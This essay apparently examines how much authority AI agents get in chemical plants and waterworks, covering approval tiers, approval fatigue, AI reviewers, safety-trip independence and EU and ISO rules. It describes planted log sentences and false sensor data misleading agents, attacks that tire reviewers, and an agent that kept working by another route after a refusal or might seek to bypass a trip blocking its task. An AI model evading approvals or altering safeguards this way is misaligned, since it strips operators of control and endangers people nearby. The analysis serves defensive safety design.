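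| Adjust within limits | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Single, or bounded if slow | Dual |
| Operate equipment | Bounded | Bounded | Single | Dual | Dual |
| Reconfigure controls | Bounded | Bounded | Change review | Change review | Closed |
| Alter safeguards | Single | Change review | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Safeguards are mostly closed because altering one weakens the protection against every later mistake. Several other cells are open to dispute.

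**Observing dangerous equipment.** Standing permission is not a sufficient control for all equipment, even though reading moves nothing. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that a joint advisory by US agencies in August 2026 described attackers who use AI-written scripts to get into Siemens industrial controllers, then use read access to prepare for later writes. If an agent can read every program and trip setting, an attacker who steals its credentials will find much of that preparation already done. For observation, the column therefore refers to the equipment that the data describes, and "bounded" means a list of named values. The agent will sometimes need a value that is not on the list, and an engineer will have to add it.

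**Advice with severe consequences.** The operator's own decision serves as the single approval, which adds no extra step if the operator checks independent readings before acting. The next column lists dual approval, even though operators elsewhere act on their own judgement, because the standard's example of a setpoint on a critical process applies whether the idea came from an agent or a person. If the requirement applied only to commands, an agent that needed two approvals for a change could recommend it to one operator instead. A warning that something is wrong counts as observation and should never wait for approval.

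**Small adjustments to the reactor.** The feed calculation missed its target with only a hard limit and met it with an independent approval added, which supports single approval. The argument for bounded permission is that a small change leaves the operator more time to respond. If the feed rises by only 1 per cent and the coolant valve is stuck, the operator has about 12 minutes between the alarm and the trip, compared with under four if the feed doubles. The plant may then be able to count the operator's response to the alarm instead of the approval, which gives at best the same one-in-ten protection. The limits must also cap the total change, because small steps add up. If the alarm shares a thermometer with the controller, or the operator has no time to respond, the cell goes back to single approval.

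**Replacing a faulty sensor's reading.** On the reactor, this reconfigures the controls and could have severe consequences, so it needs a change review. There is no time for a review in the minutes after a sensor drifts, but the team can hold one beforehand and authorise replacing a specific sensor's reading with a calculated value, within two degrees of the last good reading, for up to an hour. Software then enforces those terms as a bounded permission. Honeywell's pre-verified responses appear to work similarly.

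**Control programs where a failure could kill people off site.** A plant could let the agent load a new program here after a review, as it can where consequences are severe, but barring the agent gives up very little. Once the team has agreed on the program, an engineer can load it in minutes, while the agent's write access would remain a possible route for errors and attackers all year. The same argument has some force for severe consequences, and a cautious plant could reasonably bar the agent there too.

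### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise plants to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's responses, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest putting the recommendations of passive AI systems through the plant's existing change management, and think language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

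This is voluntary advice, not a ban. It is compatible with most of the table, although "limit" leaves open how much unsupervised control is acceptable.

Later guidance on agents is stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by cybersecurity agencies from five countries and announced by CISA (2026) in May 2026, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Under this guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary, and the agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

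The May guidance also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person join them in approving high-stakes ones. The table has no tier for approval by agents. Agents built on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so a second agent is better as an extra check than as a substitute for a person.

The biggest difference is that the agencies would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A plant that followed this literally would leave the right-hand side of the table empty, apart perhaps from observation and advice. The agencies' reason is that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, and they wrote mainly about office and business computing. For a plant's first year with an agent, their rule is probably better. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated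 the advice to keep a person reviewing and approving agents' actions. In October the US National Security Agency urged owners of military and national-security plants to verify users, devices and communications continuously, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

### Towards a safe state and away from it

The table would be dangerous if applied without exceptions. It requires dual approval to start the reactor's standby coolant pump, because this counts as operating equipment with severe consequences. But without cooling, the reactor reaches the trip point in about 15 minutes, and on a night shift one of the two approvers may be at the far end of the site.

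The usual view is that an action towards a safe state should need less permission than an action away from it, because delaying it can do more harm. If an approver takes ten minutes over a feed increase, the plant loses a little production, but a ten-minute delay in restoring the cooling uses up most of the time before the trip. IEC 62443-3-3 likewise advises against dual approval where people need an immediate response, and gives emergency shutdown as an example.

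Designers can build this difference into what the agent does when nobody answers. If an action moves the process away from the safe state, the agent does not act without approval. If an action moves the process towards the safe state, the agent announces it and goes ahead unless someone objects within, say, two minutes. This second form is human-on-the-loop control, used where the time limit is known and the default is the safer choice.

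#### Emergency shutdown

The strength of the argument depends on what else protects the plant. Suppose a burst vessel would cost $100 million, including harm to people, and a needless stop costs $22,000, roughly the average in *OperAItor*. Suppose also that the agent stops the reactor through the ordinary feed valve, so its stop works even when the trip fails, and that waiting for approval would make the stop useless.

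With the trip and the relief valve both in service, a missed stop leads to a burst one time in 10,000, an average loss of $10,000. Unapproved stops pay for themselves only if about 70 per cent are justified. If the trip is out of service for testing, a missed stop leads to a burst one time in 100, an average loss of $1 million, and only about 2 per cent of unapproved stops need to be justified.

These invented numbers illustrate that letting an agent stop the process without approval is most valuable on days when other protection is missing. On ordinary days, an agent that stops too readily mainly wastes money. Plants can probably accept that waste, because the staff who grant the permission cannot be sure which days are ordinary.

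#### Shutdowns that create hazards

The argument fails if nobody has worked out which state is safe. In Pakala and Diedrich's demonstration, the software refuses to close a tank's inlet when the water level is below the midpoint between its upper and lower limits, because they are concerned that the water may never come back on. If that tank supplied a reactor's cooling, closing the inlet would start an accident.

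Even starting the standby pump is unsafe if a fitter has its casing open. Whether a command makes the plant safer therefore depends on the plant's state, and the agent should not judge this itself. The hazard-study team has to list the commands that do, with their conditions, for example "start the standby pump when the main pump has stopped and no permit is open on the standby pump". Any command not on the list stays in its ordinary cell, even if it seems cautious.

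#### False alarms

An agent that can stop a plant without human approval gives the same power to anyone who can mislead it. An attacker needs only a false sensor value or a sentence planted in a maintenance log, not access to the controls. At a waterworks or power station, the stoppage itself is the harm. Infosecurity Magazine links the recent controller attacks to August reports that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several US states. A false stop at a chemical plant also leads to an extra start-up, when operators have the least attention to spare. CISA and its partners warn that AI alarm errors could distract operators and cause safety incidents as well as downtime.

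The plant can make the lie harder by letting the agent stop the reactor without approval only when a second reading, from an instrument that neither the agent nor its documents can affect, also looks abnormal. This is better than requiring approval for every stop, which would solve the problem but lose the original benefit. If the second reading is normal, the agent can still call an operator or take a smaller step, such as halving the feed, which raises the balance point from 110 °C to about 122 °C and keeps some product coming.

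A subtler attack is to trigger false stops until staff lose patience and remove the agent's permission to stop the plant, then cause a real fault. If the plant has come to rely on the agent's stops, removing that permission changes a safeguard and should still go through change review. Restarting the reactor moves it away from the safe state, so the ordinary table applies, and the agent needs two people's approval to restart a plant it stopped.

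## How far a human approval can be relied on

The calculation for the example plant assumed that an approver misses one dangerous feed change in ten. That assumption is reasonable only if the approver has time to decide, information that did not come through the agent, the competence to judge it and the authority to refuse, and is still paying attention when a dangerous request arrives.

### Time to decide

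IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the interval between a failure that could cause an accident and the accident itself, if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start measuring later, at the alarm, because they want to know how long an operator has to respond. They divide how far the temperature, pressure or level is from the danger point by how fast it is changing, then check the estimate in a simulation.

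Both steps matter on the example reactor. If the cooling fails completely, the temperature takes 21 minutes to reach 110 °C, but only 11 of those minutes come after the alarm. Dividing the remaining 22 degrees by the warming rate at the alarm, about 1 °C a minute, gives 21 minutes instead of 11 because it ignores the reaction speeding up.

Guidance varies widely on how long an operator needs. According to Akintoye and Harrow, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safeguard. exida's consultancy paper *Saved by the Bell* (2009) credits an operator with responding correctly nine times in ten, but only with more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and constant monitoring. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello,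 2026) accepts much shorter times of more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than ten for one that involves going out to the equipment. (An IPL, or independent protection layer, is a safeguard that counts in the calculation.) It usually limits the response to half of the process safety time, so a control-room response needs a process safety time of more than ten minutes.

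| What has gone wrong on the reactor | Time from alarm to 110 °C | More than 10 minutes? | At least 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 1 per cent too high, coolant valve stuck | 20 minutes | Yes | Borderline |
| Cooling has failed completely | 11 minutes | Barely | No |
| Feed doubled, coolant valve stuck | 7 minutes | No | No |

A plant that lets the agent make 1 per cent changes without approval, and counts on the operator to respond to the alarm instead, is relying on the first row. EEMUA's guidance supports this less than the newer paper does. Companies disagree just as much. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave operators' alarm responses no credit in their risk calculations, while others let them reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 100.

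Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarm responses. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and seven of the 12 averages were over five minutes. The reactor's operator has about five minutes between the alarm and the trip, so these results suggest the trip would often act before the operator.

A late approval matters most when the action is meant to correct a fault. Suppose the main coolant pump stops and the agent notices only when the alarm sounds ten minutes later. It asks to start the standby pump, and the operator takes five minutes to approve, the decision time that Bridges and colleagues assign to a clear alarm on a simple process. The trip acts at about the same moment. If a second approver takes another five minutes, the approval arrives about a minute before the temperature reaches 110 °C. But if the agent detects the pump's stop signal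 within a minute, a five-minute approval is complete before the alarm sounds. Earlier detection helps more here than faster approval. Where it isn't possible, the plant needs to authorise the pump start beforehand.

### Attention after fifty requests

Most of the data on how closely people check what they approve comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

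A high approval rate is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue, since most requests are harmless. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI, which cannot get tired, approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Planted requests are a better test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts with its own software, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. I expect a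 plant operator to be more careful, but these limitations do not easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

Human approval catches more overreach in some settings than in others. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds decide whether to approve each step of an assistant's simulated day. They blocked 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts were in plain language. Because 7 of the 18 actions were out of bounds, participants also had much more reason to stay alert than an operator whose agent makes one dangerous request in a thousand.

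If the plant's approver missed as many dangerous changes as Anthropic's testers did, approval would only cut the accident frequency from 2 to about 1.7 in 100,000 a year, and the plant would still not meet its target.

Bridges and colleagues build repetition into their estimate of human error. They start from an error probability of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for conditions such as fatigue and poor displays, and by a practice factor:

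(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

Here n is the number of times a year that one operator carries out the response. Practice helps up to about 650 repetitions a year, beyond which the second term dominates. The factor is about 1.9 at 2,000 repetitions and about 160 at 20,000, where the error probability reaches 0.13, too high to earn any credit. The formula is for alarm responses and may not apply well to approvals, but it suggests that a plant should cap the number of requests per person as well as the number of changes.

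Control rooms had to deal with alarm overload long before AI agents. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. Attackers could deliberately create a similar barrage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

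### What the approver can see

An approver who reads only the agent's summary is not independent, because the summary can contain the agent's own errors. Suppose the agent in the earlier case misreads the raw material's strength as 25 per cent instead of 50 and asks to double the feed. Its summary can contain the same error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can see into the loop independently.

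Showing the operator the raw command is not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effects. A similar prompt in process control would show "feed setpoint: 200 per cent" and leave the operator to work out the heat balance.

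A better display for this request would look something like this:

| What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Feed setpoint: 100 per cent of normal now, 200 per cent requested | The command itself |
| Raw material strength: 50 per cent, sampled this morning | The laboratory |
| Balance point: 110 °C now, 98 °C after the change, with the trip at 95 °C | The plant's own heat-balance calculation |
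| Coolant flow, as measured | A flow meter that the agent cannot write to |
| The agent's reasons | The agent, shown last |

The second line exposes the error, and the third shows why it matters. Measured flow is better evidence than the valve position on the control screen. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open.

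The agent's reasons come last because of anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. For severe actions, the display could require the approver to enter a suitable feed rate before showing the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits requests that can wait.

### Competence and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a plant, refusing an agent's request often takes more effort than approving it, because operators then have to solve the problem themselves.

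*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the errors worse. It did not make them more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. The AI improved performance overall, so a biased approver with a good assistant may still do better than an unaided one.

Training probably helps reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same survey experiment to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and to 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. But participants were not randomly assigned to military training,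 and cadets may differ from the public in other ways, so the experiment can't show that training caused the difference.

The same paper cites earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the agent may therefore lead its approvers to make more of these errors. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. A plant that wants competent approvers should probably have them run the reactor themselves occasionally.

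### Standing to refuse

The evidence on approvers' standing to refuse comes mostly from accidents. HSE's list of failures at Milford Haven includes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An approver faces a milder pressure to keep the process running with every request, because people see the disruption from a needless refusal the same day but never see the accident that a correct one prevents.

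A refusal may not stop an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent carry on by another route, without knowing whether it still respected the intended boundary. Likewise, if an operator refuses to double the feed, the agent may ask for a 50 per cent increase, then for a change to the recorded strength of the raw material. A refusal should therefore cover the purpose of the action as well as the command. Repeated refusals should also stop the task, as they already do with OpenAI's reviewer.

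### Fewer and better requests

HSE advises that every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Applying the same test to approval requests would remove many of them. If nobody can say what the approver should check, the request belongs in another tier.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, because by the time a dangerous action arrives the reviewer is approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's data are consistent with this, as users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. However, users may reject plans as a matter of taste, so the higher rate shows that they read plans, but not necessarily that they catch dangerous ones.

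Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, the group whose system prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group without prioritisation. About the same number of alarms went off in both groups, so the benefit seems to have come from the ranking. Prioritisation made no significant difference to errors in two calmer scenarios.

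### Approving limits in advance

Another option is to approve a range once instead of each action within it. Yan tested something similar by having 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower. Participants who set rules also blocked fewer out-of-bounds actions, about 40 per cent compared with 60 per cent among those who approved every action individually.

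The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds requests that came back to them. The 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Not all participants were randomly assigned, and household permissions are very different from feed limits. Still, a limit on the reactor helps only if it makes the decision in advance, as a hard maximum of 105 per cent of the normal feed does. A rule to "ask the operator above 100 per cent" creates more prompts.

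### A second model as reviewer

AI reviewers have the best test results of any response so far to the limits of human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and did not get worse over a session. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and that sessions stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

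The same experiment suggests that having a person review the commands the software check lets through would add little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the software alone. A person who sees only a few requests may do better, but the experiment did not test this.

These results concern computer commands, and both companies were evaluating their own products. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. A reviewing model that reads the same wrong records as the agent is no more independent than a person who does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In a plant, a reviewing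 model makes sense as a filter before the human approver, with its own access to the instruments and no power to approve severe actions alone.

### Drills and planted requests

Operators passed all 98 drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, which each took about 15 minutes. If the drills can be pooled, the failure rate is probably below about 3 per cent. But a supervisor started each drill by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills tested whether operators knew what to do and could do it in time, not whether they would have noticed the alarm.

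Approvers need to be tested on whether they notice wrong requests, since noticing is most of the job. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong requests, which would test this. An approver would have to catch 30 of them in a row to support the assumed miss rate of one in ten at 95 per cent confidence, which would take about seven months at one a week. Some should come late in a night shift, after a long run of harmless requests, because that is when Anthropic's testers did worst.

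## Whether agents should be allowed to alter safeguards

People who approve an agent's requests will miss some dangerous ones, so a plant also needs protection that works when nobody has noticed the mistake. On the example reactor, the trip and the relief valve provide this protection. The table of tiers therefore bars agents from making most changes to safeguards, even with a person's approval. This is the strictest rule in the scheme, and the objections to it are worth considering.

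### The argument from independence

The rule rests on three premises:

1. Any controller can be wrong, whether it is a person, a conventional program or an agent.
2. A plant can count on a safeguard only if it is independent of the thing it guards against.
3. An agent that can alter a safeguard makes that safeguard depend on the agent.

It follows that an agent must not have authority over any safeguard that the plant relies on to catch the agent's mistakes.

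Few engineers would dispute the first premise, and the second is a basic condition of layer of protection analysis. The third is less obvious, because an agent could have access to a trip for years and never misuse it. The access matters because one mistake can make the agent both introduce a dangerous change and disable the safeguard against it. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that every thermometer on the reactor reads 10 °C too high. To compensate, it raises the setpoint, the alarm and the trip by 10 °C each, which would be reasonable if the belief were true. The reactor then runs at 90 °C, and if the cooling fails, the trip acts only 75 seconds before the reactor reaches 110 °C.

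In the worked example, with a hard limit and an independent approval, the agent's feed changes caused 2 accidents in a million years, assuming the trip fails one time in 100. If the agent has also disabled the trip in one in ten of the cases where it makes a dangerous feed change, the frequency rises to about 22 in a million years, more than twice the target. To meet the target, that share would have to stay below about 4 per cent. No plant could measure a share that small, because the agent makes only two dangerous changes a year.

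The argument covers only safeguards that the plant relies on. The worst outcome at the rinse tank is water at 55 °C, so the table lets an agent alter the tank's alarm after a change review. The argument also applies to people, because an operator who sets the feed and can bypass the trip without a second person creates the same dependence. A plant that allows this has a weakness to fix, and the practice doesn't justify giving agents the same access.

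Koelemij argues that no AI or optimisation system should change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards, and that no system should be both optimiser and protector. Koelemij also considers an attacker who feeds an agent false data, so that its decisions are logical but unsafe. If that agent can alter the trip, the attacker needs to deceive only one system. Koelemij notes that most AI safety methods, such as training and output filters, influence a model's behaviour without removing its ability to do harm, whereas process engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard where they can. Denying the agent access to the trip is closer to the engineers' approach.

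CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar rule for a different reason, which is reliability. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since a model can invent plausible but false information and pass it to operators. This advice is narrower than Koelemij's position in that it names only language models. The agencies' own list of industrial uses of AI includes small pre-trained models that help local controllers maintain a known safe state. The advice is also broader, because it covers safety decisions that do not involve altering a safeguard.

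The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and they have improved since the agencies published it in December 2025. The independence argument holds up better. Without the trip, the example plant could tolerate only 1 dangerous change in 20,000, even with the hard limit, the approval and the relief valve all in place. An agent could in principle be that reliable, but a trial to demonstrate it would take 30 years.

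### Bypassing a trip for testing

Plants already switch off safeguards on purpose. Technicians often bypass a trip during a proof test so that the test does not shut the plant down, and sometimes forget to remove the bypass. If that happened after one yearly test in 100 and nobody noticed until the next test, it would double the example trip's failure probability. An agent could check the conditions every time and would be less likely to lose track of time, so it might well manage bypasses more carefully than people.

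Most of that benefit is available without letting the agent operate the bypass:

| Step | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Drafts the request, with a reason and a time limit | Decide whether the test should go ahead |
| Check | Looks for open permits, planned start-ups and faults in other safeguards | Confirm the results from the plant's own records |
| Perform | Nothing | A technician applies the bypass |
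| Watch | Reads the temperature and the bypass status, and can stop the reactor | An operator stays on hand |
| Restore | Warns when the time is up | A technician removes the bypass, and a colleague checks |

The plant should also suspend the agent's permission to change the feed until the trip is back in service, because a dangerous feed change is about 100 times as likely to end in an accident while the trip is bypassed.

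Proposing a bypass is still advice with severe consequences, and it needs the most suspicion when the trip blocks the agent's own task. If a trip keeps stopping an agent from finishing a batch at a higher temperature, for example, the agent might conclude that the trip needs testing. The request should therefore list the agent's recent actions on the same equipment. A plant could also reject any bypass proposal from an agent whose own changes have recently set off the trip.

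### Dead trips and false alarms

The best reason to give agents a closer view of safeguards is that trips can break without anyone noticing, and an agent that reads every instrument may be the first to notice. The example trip breaks 0.02 times a year and stays broken for half a year on average. If an agent found nine in ten of these faults within a day, and technicians repaired them promptly, the trip's failure probability would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Nine in ten is probably optimistic, because an agent can spot a drifting thermometer by comparing it with others nearby, but a shut-off valve that has stuck open looks normal until somebody tries to close it.

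The agent needs only read access to find the fault, and a technician can then repair it. If the reactor overheats before the technician arrives, the agent can do what the trip should have done by closing the ordinary feed valve and requesting emergency cooling, neither of which alters a safeguard.

A false alarm is a harder case. Suppose the trip's thermometer drifts upwards and reads 94 °C while the reactor is at 80 °C. The trip is about to stop a healthy plant, and the agent can see from the other instruments that the reading is probably wrong. On the invented costs used earlier, overriding the trip would save $22,000 if the agent is right. If the agent is wrong, only the relief valve is left to protect the reactor, and the average loss is $1 million. The agent would have to be right about 98 times in 100 to break even. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 140 such cases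 without a mistake, far more than a well-run reactor should produce. Simulated cases would help only if they included the faults most likely to mislead the agent.

It is better to accept the shutdown, or to design the trip so that one bad sensor can't cause it. A common arrangement uses three thermometers and acts when two exceed the limit, so no one has to override the trip when a single sensor drifts.

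### Protection that learns

Fixed logic can miss warning signs. The example trip does not respond to the margin lost when the feed doubles, whereas a learned model that estimated the remaining margin could act much sooner. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) expects that people would currently ask why an engineer had risked using AI in a safety function. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, adds that engineers may one day have to defend leaving it out if it would have prevented an accident.

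This is a good argument for learned safeguards, but it does not support letting agents alter them. Engineers could train a model, freeze it, test it and install it as a second trip without giving the agent that runs the plant any access to it. A safeguard's independence depends more on who can change it and what information it shares with the agent than on how it computes its answer. The learned trip should therefore use its own instruments and a different model from the agent's. It should also work alongside the fixed trip, so that either can stop the reactor, although this will cause more needless shutdowns. In this case, an ordinary heat-balance calculation might be enough, without any learning.

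Koelemij would object even to this, and considers opaque or adaptive AI inside a protection layer extremely difficult to justify. That is a separate claim about whether engineers can verify such a system, a question standards bodies are still working on.

### The ISO/IEC grades

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers trips and similar systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Its example classification has two axes, one for how a system uses AI and one for how well engineers can verify the technology.

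The usage levels are as follows, with illustrations from the example plant:

| Level | Use of AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A learned model triggers the trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the trip's program |
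| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An agent changes the feed, and so how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An agent reads a copy of the plant's data |

On the other axis, Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II also needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, and a large language model is probably in Class III.

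An agent that can rewrite the trip does not fit any level neatly, but A1 is the closest because the agent's decisions would determine what the safety function does. For Class III technology at that level, the report identified no suitable set of properties and methods in 2024.

More surprisingly, the same conclusion applies at level C. The report's example of this level is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which is what the feed agent does. Read literally, a plant could not use this scheme to justify a language-model agent that changes the feed. It could do so at level D, where separation and control of the agent's behaviour ensure that it has no effect on the safety function, and existing standards are enough. Hard limits in front of the trip move the agent towards level D, which is also the only level that allows a model to go on learning in use. This reading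 of level C is strict and the example is not binding, but it shows that keeping agents away from the trip settings does not by itself make them harmless to the trip.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain actual requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, engineers should use the first part together with existing safety standards. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that the comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a consultancy with a voting member in the drafting group, still described the specification as a draft in June and warned that its content could change.

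### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and of critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this infrastructure as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list covers a waterworks but not the example chemical plant.

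The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation and automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the purpose, so without the failure test it could avoid the duties that apply to safety components by calling its agent an efficiency tool.

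An agent might adjust the chlorine dose at a waterworks to save chemicals, while an independent analyser closes the dosing valve if the dose gets too high. The amended definition leaves open whether the agent's failure "endangers" anyone when the analyser would probably catch it. The agent is high-risk if the assessment ignores safeguards, as a hazard study does when it sets consequence levels, but it may not be if the assessment counts them. If the agent can also change the analyser's limit, however, the public has no independent protection against its mistakes, and it is hard to argue that its failure would not endanger people.

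A recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A waterworks arguably needs its chlorine dosing to function, so on this reading the Act might not cover some of the agents with the most authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle whether it does, because the guidelines are not binding and the draft predates the new definition.

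If an agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the agent must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor its operation, and keep its logs for at least six months. The July amendment left both articles unchanged. These duties address much of what makes human approval unreliable but do not prohibit an agent from altering a trip. A plant could therefore comply with the oversight rules and still have no independent safeguard.

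The same amendment also postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and have none of these duties for years. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's underlying model would count as a significant change.

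### Self-evolving safety functions in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer to the independence rule. It covers equipment such as excavators and industrial robots, and requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Such a control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

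The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify the settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, if an excavator stops its bucket when a person comes within five metres, an agent could not shorten that distance to finish a trench sooner.

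The July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the ban on hazardous changes to safety settings will be the closest EU product law comes to a closed tier, and it will not cover the trip on a chemical reactor unless that equipment counts as machinery.

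## Checking each command before it reaches the plant

An agent that cannot alter the safety trip can still request a dangerous feed rate. Many recent systems therefore use a separate, conventional program to test each command the agent proposes, and only that program can pass commands to the controls.

### Proposing, checking and executing

In the cycle Vyas and colleagues describe, software puts the plant's state, the detected fault and the relevant plant knowledge into the agent's prompt. The agent returns a proposal in a fixed format, and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to the next prompt and the agent tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, a fallback that engineers designed beforehand takes over.

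The checker is usually deterministic, so the same command in the same plant state always gets the same verdict. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a sentence planted in a maintenance log can change its answer. However, a deterministic checker can still have wrong rules, which it will apply consistently.

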